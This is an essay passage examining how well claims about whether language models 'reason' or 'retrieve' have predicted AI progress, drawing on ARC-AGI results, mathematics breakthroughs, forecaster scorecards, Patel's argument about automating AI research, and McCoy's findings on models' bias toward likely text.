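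What a mechanism can do may change with the size of the model, its training and the tools around it. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks reasoning models mostly do approximate retrieval, but he told Quanta Magazine that a model has an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps its training lets it follow, and that the Apple study of puzzles exposed this limit. Newer models appear to have longer horizons, though the gains are uneven. Someone can therefore believe that models mostly retrieve and still expect them to keep improving.

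### "Three plus five equals"

The fairest test of the argument from retrieval uses predictions that people wrote down at the time. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people who had denied that AI could do the latest thing say that of course it can and nobody ever denied it.

Bender and Koller made an unusually clear prediction in an appendix to their 2020 paper about the octopus. They asked GPT-2 five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. They thought such problems require a model to connect language to something outside it, in this case arithmetic.

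The prediction failed before Bender and Koller presented their paper. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, answered every two-digit addition problem correctly when the prompt included some solved examples.

This doesn't show that GPT-3 understood numbers. A model can complete "Three plus five equals" by recalling a common phrase, so even a system that only repeats its training text should be able to do it. Bender and Koller could have been right that models lack meaning but wrong about what models can do without it. Five attempts by one model with 774 million weights were also weak evidence about all future models.

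### The wall

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "fundamentally a technique for recognizing patterns". He thought it worked best where rough results are good enough. He also saw signs that making models larger no longer helped much with reasoning or common sense, and suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He proposed combining networks with symbol manipulation, which applies exact rules to variables, as algebra and ordinary software do.

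Marcus could cite real failures. He and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries 3 to 1.

Models have since become much better at reasoning tasks, so the essay was a poor guide to what was coming. But developers did more than make models larger. Writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) lists four drivers of progress: the first phase of training, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI (artificial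 general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Recent progress doesn't test that claim very well, because training and tools changed along with scale. Two years after the essay, Marcus wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns".

Marcus could say that a model that writes a program and runs it is a hybrid of the kind he recommended. That seems fair, but a network that recognises patterns learned to write the exact rules itself, which counts against using "pattern recognition" to predict that progress would stall.

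### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that memorised solutions would help little. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 Chollet wrote that language models are "very much limited to retrieval of memorized programs" and can't put together a new program for an unfamiliar task. But he made exceptions for models that adapt to a task while solving it and for models inside "a search loop", in which software tries many candidate programs.

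Two years later, the best systems are close to the maximum score on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a special set-up, and the best score in the competition, where systems have to run offline, was 72.56%.

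One competitor's system shows how a model can get this far. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built it on an open model from the Qwen family:

- For the grid puzzles, several agents write programs that might transform the grids correctly and test them. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.
- For the games, each agent tries short batches of moves to test its guesses about the rules. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse.

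On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices, none of them decisive.

This is close to the search loop that Chollet had exempted, so his claim about models on their own may still hold. But anyone who remembered only the claim that language models can't handle novelty, and forecast low scores for AI systems, would have been badly wrong, because a model can do things inside a loop that it can't do alone.

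Much smaller changes to the set-up can also matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics, did badly on these games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. OpenAI then let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and compress its history when it grew too long, and the model solved all six levels with the same weights.

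ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that it scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own software. Two people who forecast 60% and 100% for this model could both claim to be right, unless they had agreed on the set-up beforehand.

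Models with high scores may not be solving the puzzles the way Chollet intended. A study by Melanie Mitchell's group found that reasoning models can do very well on similar visual puzzles by using what it called surface-level shortcuts. The forecasts of low scores were wrong, but the new scores don't show how much of the success comes from shortcuts.

### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved one by showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able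 to know the causes of things*). By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) could refer to AI proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and of "problems of similar stature".

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this, in a 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, yet he gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This is the distinction between retrieval and reasoning again, and relying on it led a careful forecaster to an estimate that was far too low.

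Like the unit distance proof, these results don't show that the opposite label is correct. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is still very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that, if so, they solved a Millennium problem without either ability. Both may be right. Lacking an ability rules out success at a task only if the task requires that ability, and solving this problem apparently didn't require either one.

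### From real reasoning to full automation

The optimistic inference has a longer record of failure. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes a 1958 forecast by Allen Newell, who later warned psychologists about either-or questions, and Herbert Simon that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

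Simon and Newell knew their programs really reasoned because they had written the rules themselves, and one of the programs proved theorems in logic step by step. But the algorithms didn't extend to most human work, so Simon's forecast is a clear example of one that was wrong even though the programs really did reason. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often bold forecasts fail.

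Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed for a different reason, which is that their job involves more than reading scans. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. By Marcus's account, it had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022. One problem was that the systems relied mostly on images and could make little use of the text about a patient's history. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has since admitted that the job predictions were wrong.

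Even if AI completely masters one kind of thinking, the expected consequences may not follow. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt tells a story in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, yet progress in the field stalls. He presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction.

AI research itself provides a current test. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

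overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work on a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. The other half could be waiting for experiments to run, or people checking the AI's work.

Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time a company's projects need, and the company then has AI write all of its code. Even if the AI writes code instantly, the projects can go at most 1.25 times as fast. Someone who knew only that the AI could solve hard programming problems would probably expect a much larger speedup.

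The speed-up at Anthropic seems substantial. Patel reports that the evaluator METR spent three months inside the company and judged that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still led most of it.

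### How did the forecasters do?

Todd scored forecasts against what happened over about 18 months:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | By the end of 2026, AI does three-hour tasks with 80% reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
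| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, even though superforecasters have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By one estimate, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive.

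These misses aren't independent. If overall progress speeds up, mathematics and programming scores will probably both beat expectations, and revenue may follow. A single 18-month period is also too short to show that forecasters are always too cautious. Still, the table counts against both inferences from labels, because test scores rose much faster than most people expected while the effects on the economy remained small.

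Labels explain only part of these errors. Todd mainly blames uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and a mistake about how scores grow. On the kind of curve Todd has in mind, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will therefore predict much too little progress.

### Why Patel changed his mind

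According to the Limitless Podcast, Patel once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In early 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

He did not get there by deciding that models truly reason. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and says that current models are worse than people at almost everything. His new argument has three main steps:

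1. AI has improved fastest at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, with mathematics as the clearest case.
2. AI research has many problems of this kind. For example, anyone can measure how well a new training method makes a model predict text it hasn't seen.
3. Better methods improve models in general, so narrow skill at AI research could soon produce broad abilities.

Patel's argument may be wrong, but it includes the steps by which a narrow ability is supposed to lead to general ones, so people can dispute them. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects to the second step on the grounds that finding a measure a model can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that the important measures already exist and that past breakthroughs, such as the transformer, proved useful far beyond the tasks people invented them for.

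Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the third step, or at least its speed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will improve themselves very rapidly on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

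Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen the same models and agree on a lot about what these can do. They disagree about how heavily further progress depends on more chips and data, and settling whether today's models reason wouldn't resolve that. Erdil's earlier paper with Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, makes a related argument by comparing AI to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Erdil's forecast dates seem to have moved closer since then, although AGI and full automation may not mean quite the same thing.

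### Errors that can be predicted

Knowing something about how models work does help with narrower forecasts. To support the claim that deep learning struggles with arithmetic, Marcus's essay cites a 2022 study by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models like GPT-J did much better on sums with numbers common in the training text. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

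In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted more generally that a model trained to predict likely text would do better when the right answer is itself likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

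Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over a similar wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in ordinary text. If the model multiplies the two kinds of evidence, the combined odds favour the wrong word by 10 to 1. If better decoding favours the right word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds favour the right word by 100 to 1. The model still leans towards common words, but this rarely changes its answer.

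In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found it much better overall than earlier models. But its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 92% for the likeliest answers to 47% for the least likely. Someone who knew about GPT-4's bias towards common answers could have correctly predicted where o1 would do worse, but would have been wrong to treat GPT-4's 13% accuracy on unlikely answers as a ceiling. As of late 2026, o1 is also an old model, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current models without a new test.

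McCoy and colleagues derived this prediction from how developers train models, not from any circuit. It would hold for many mechanisms that mix an imperfect calculation with a preference for familiar text. The noisy carry prediction is about a particular mechanism, but it too covers only which sums a model will probably get wrong, not when a better model will get them right.

### Trend lines

Forecasters can estimate when AI will reach a certain level by extending a trend, without knowing the mechanism behind it. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre, did this with the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles about every seven months, a model should have a 50% chance of completing a full day's intellectual work by early 2027. The speaker called this compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots".

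Trend lines have predicted progress fairly well recently. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after he put more weight on the faster trend. But forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 21 months if each takes seven months and only 12 if each takes four. A trend can also break when whatever drives it runs out, and the trend line alone can't be used to predict when that will happen.

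An average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Suppose a trend correctly predicts that a model will decode 95% of messages next year. A company that wants to use the model on serial numbers or rare surnames still needs to know whether those make up most of the other 5%. McCoy's result is a good reason to test them separately.
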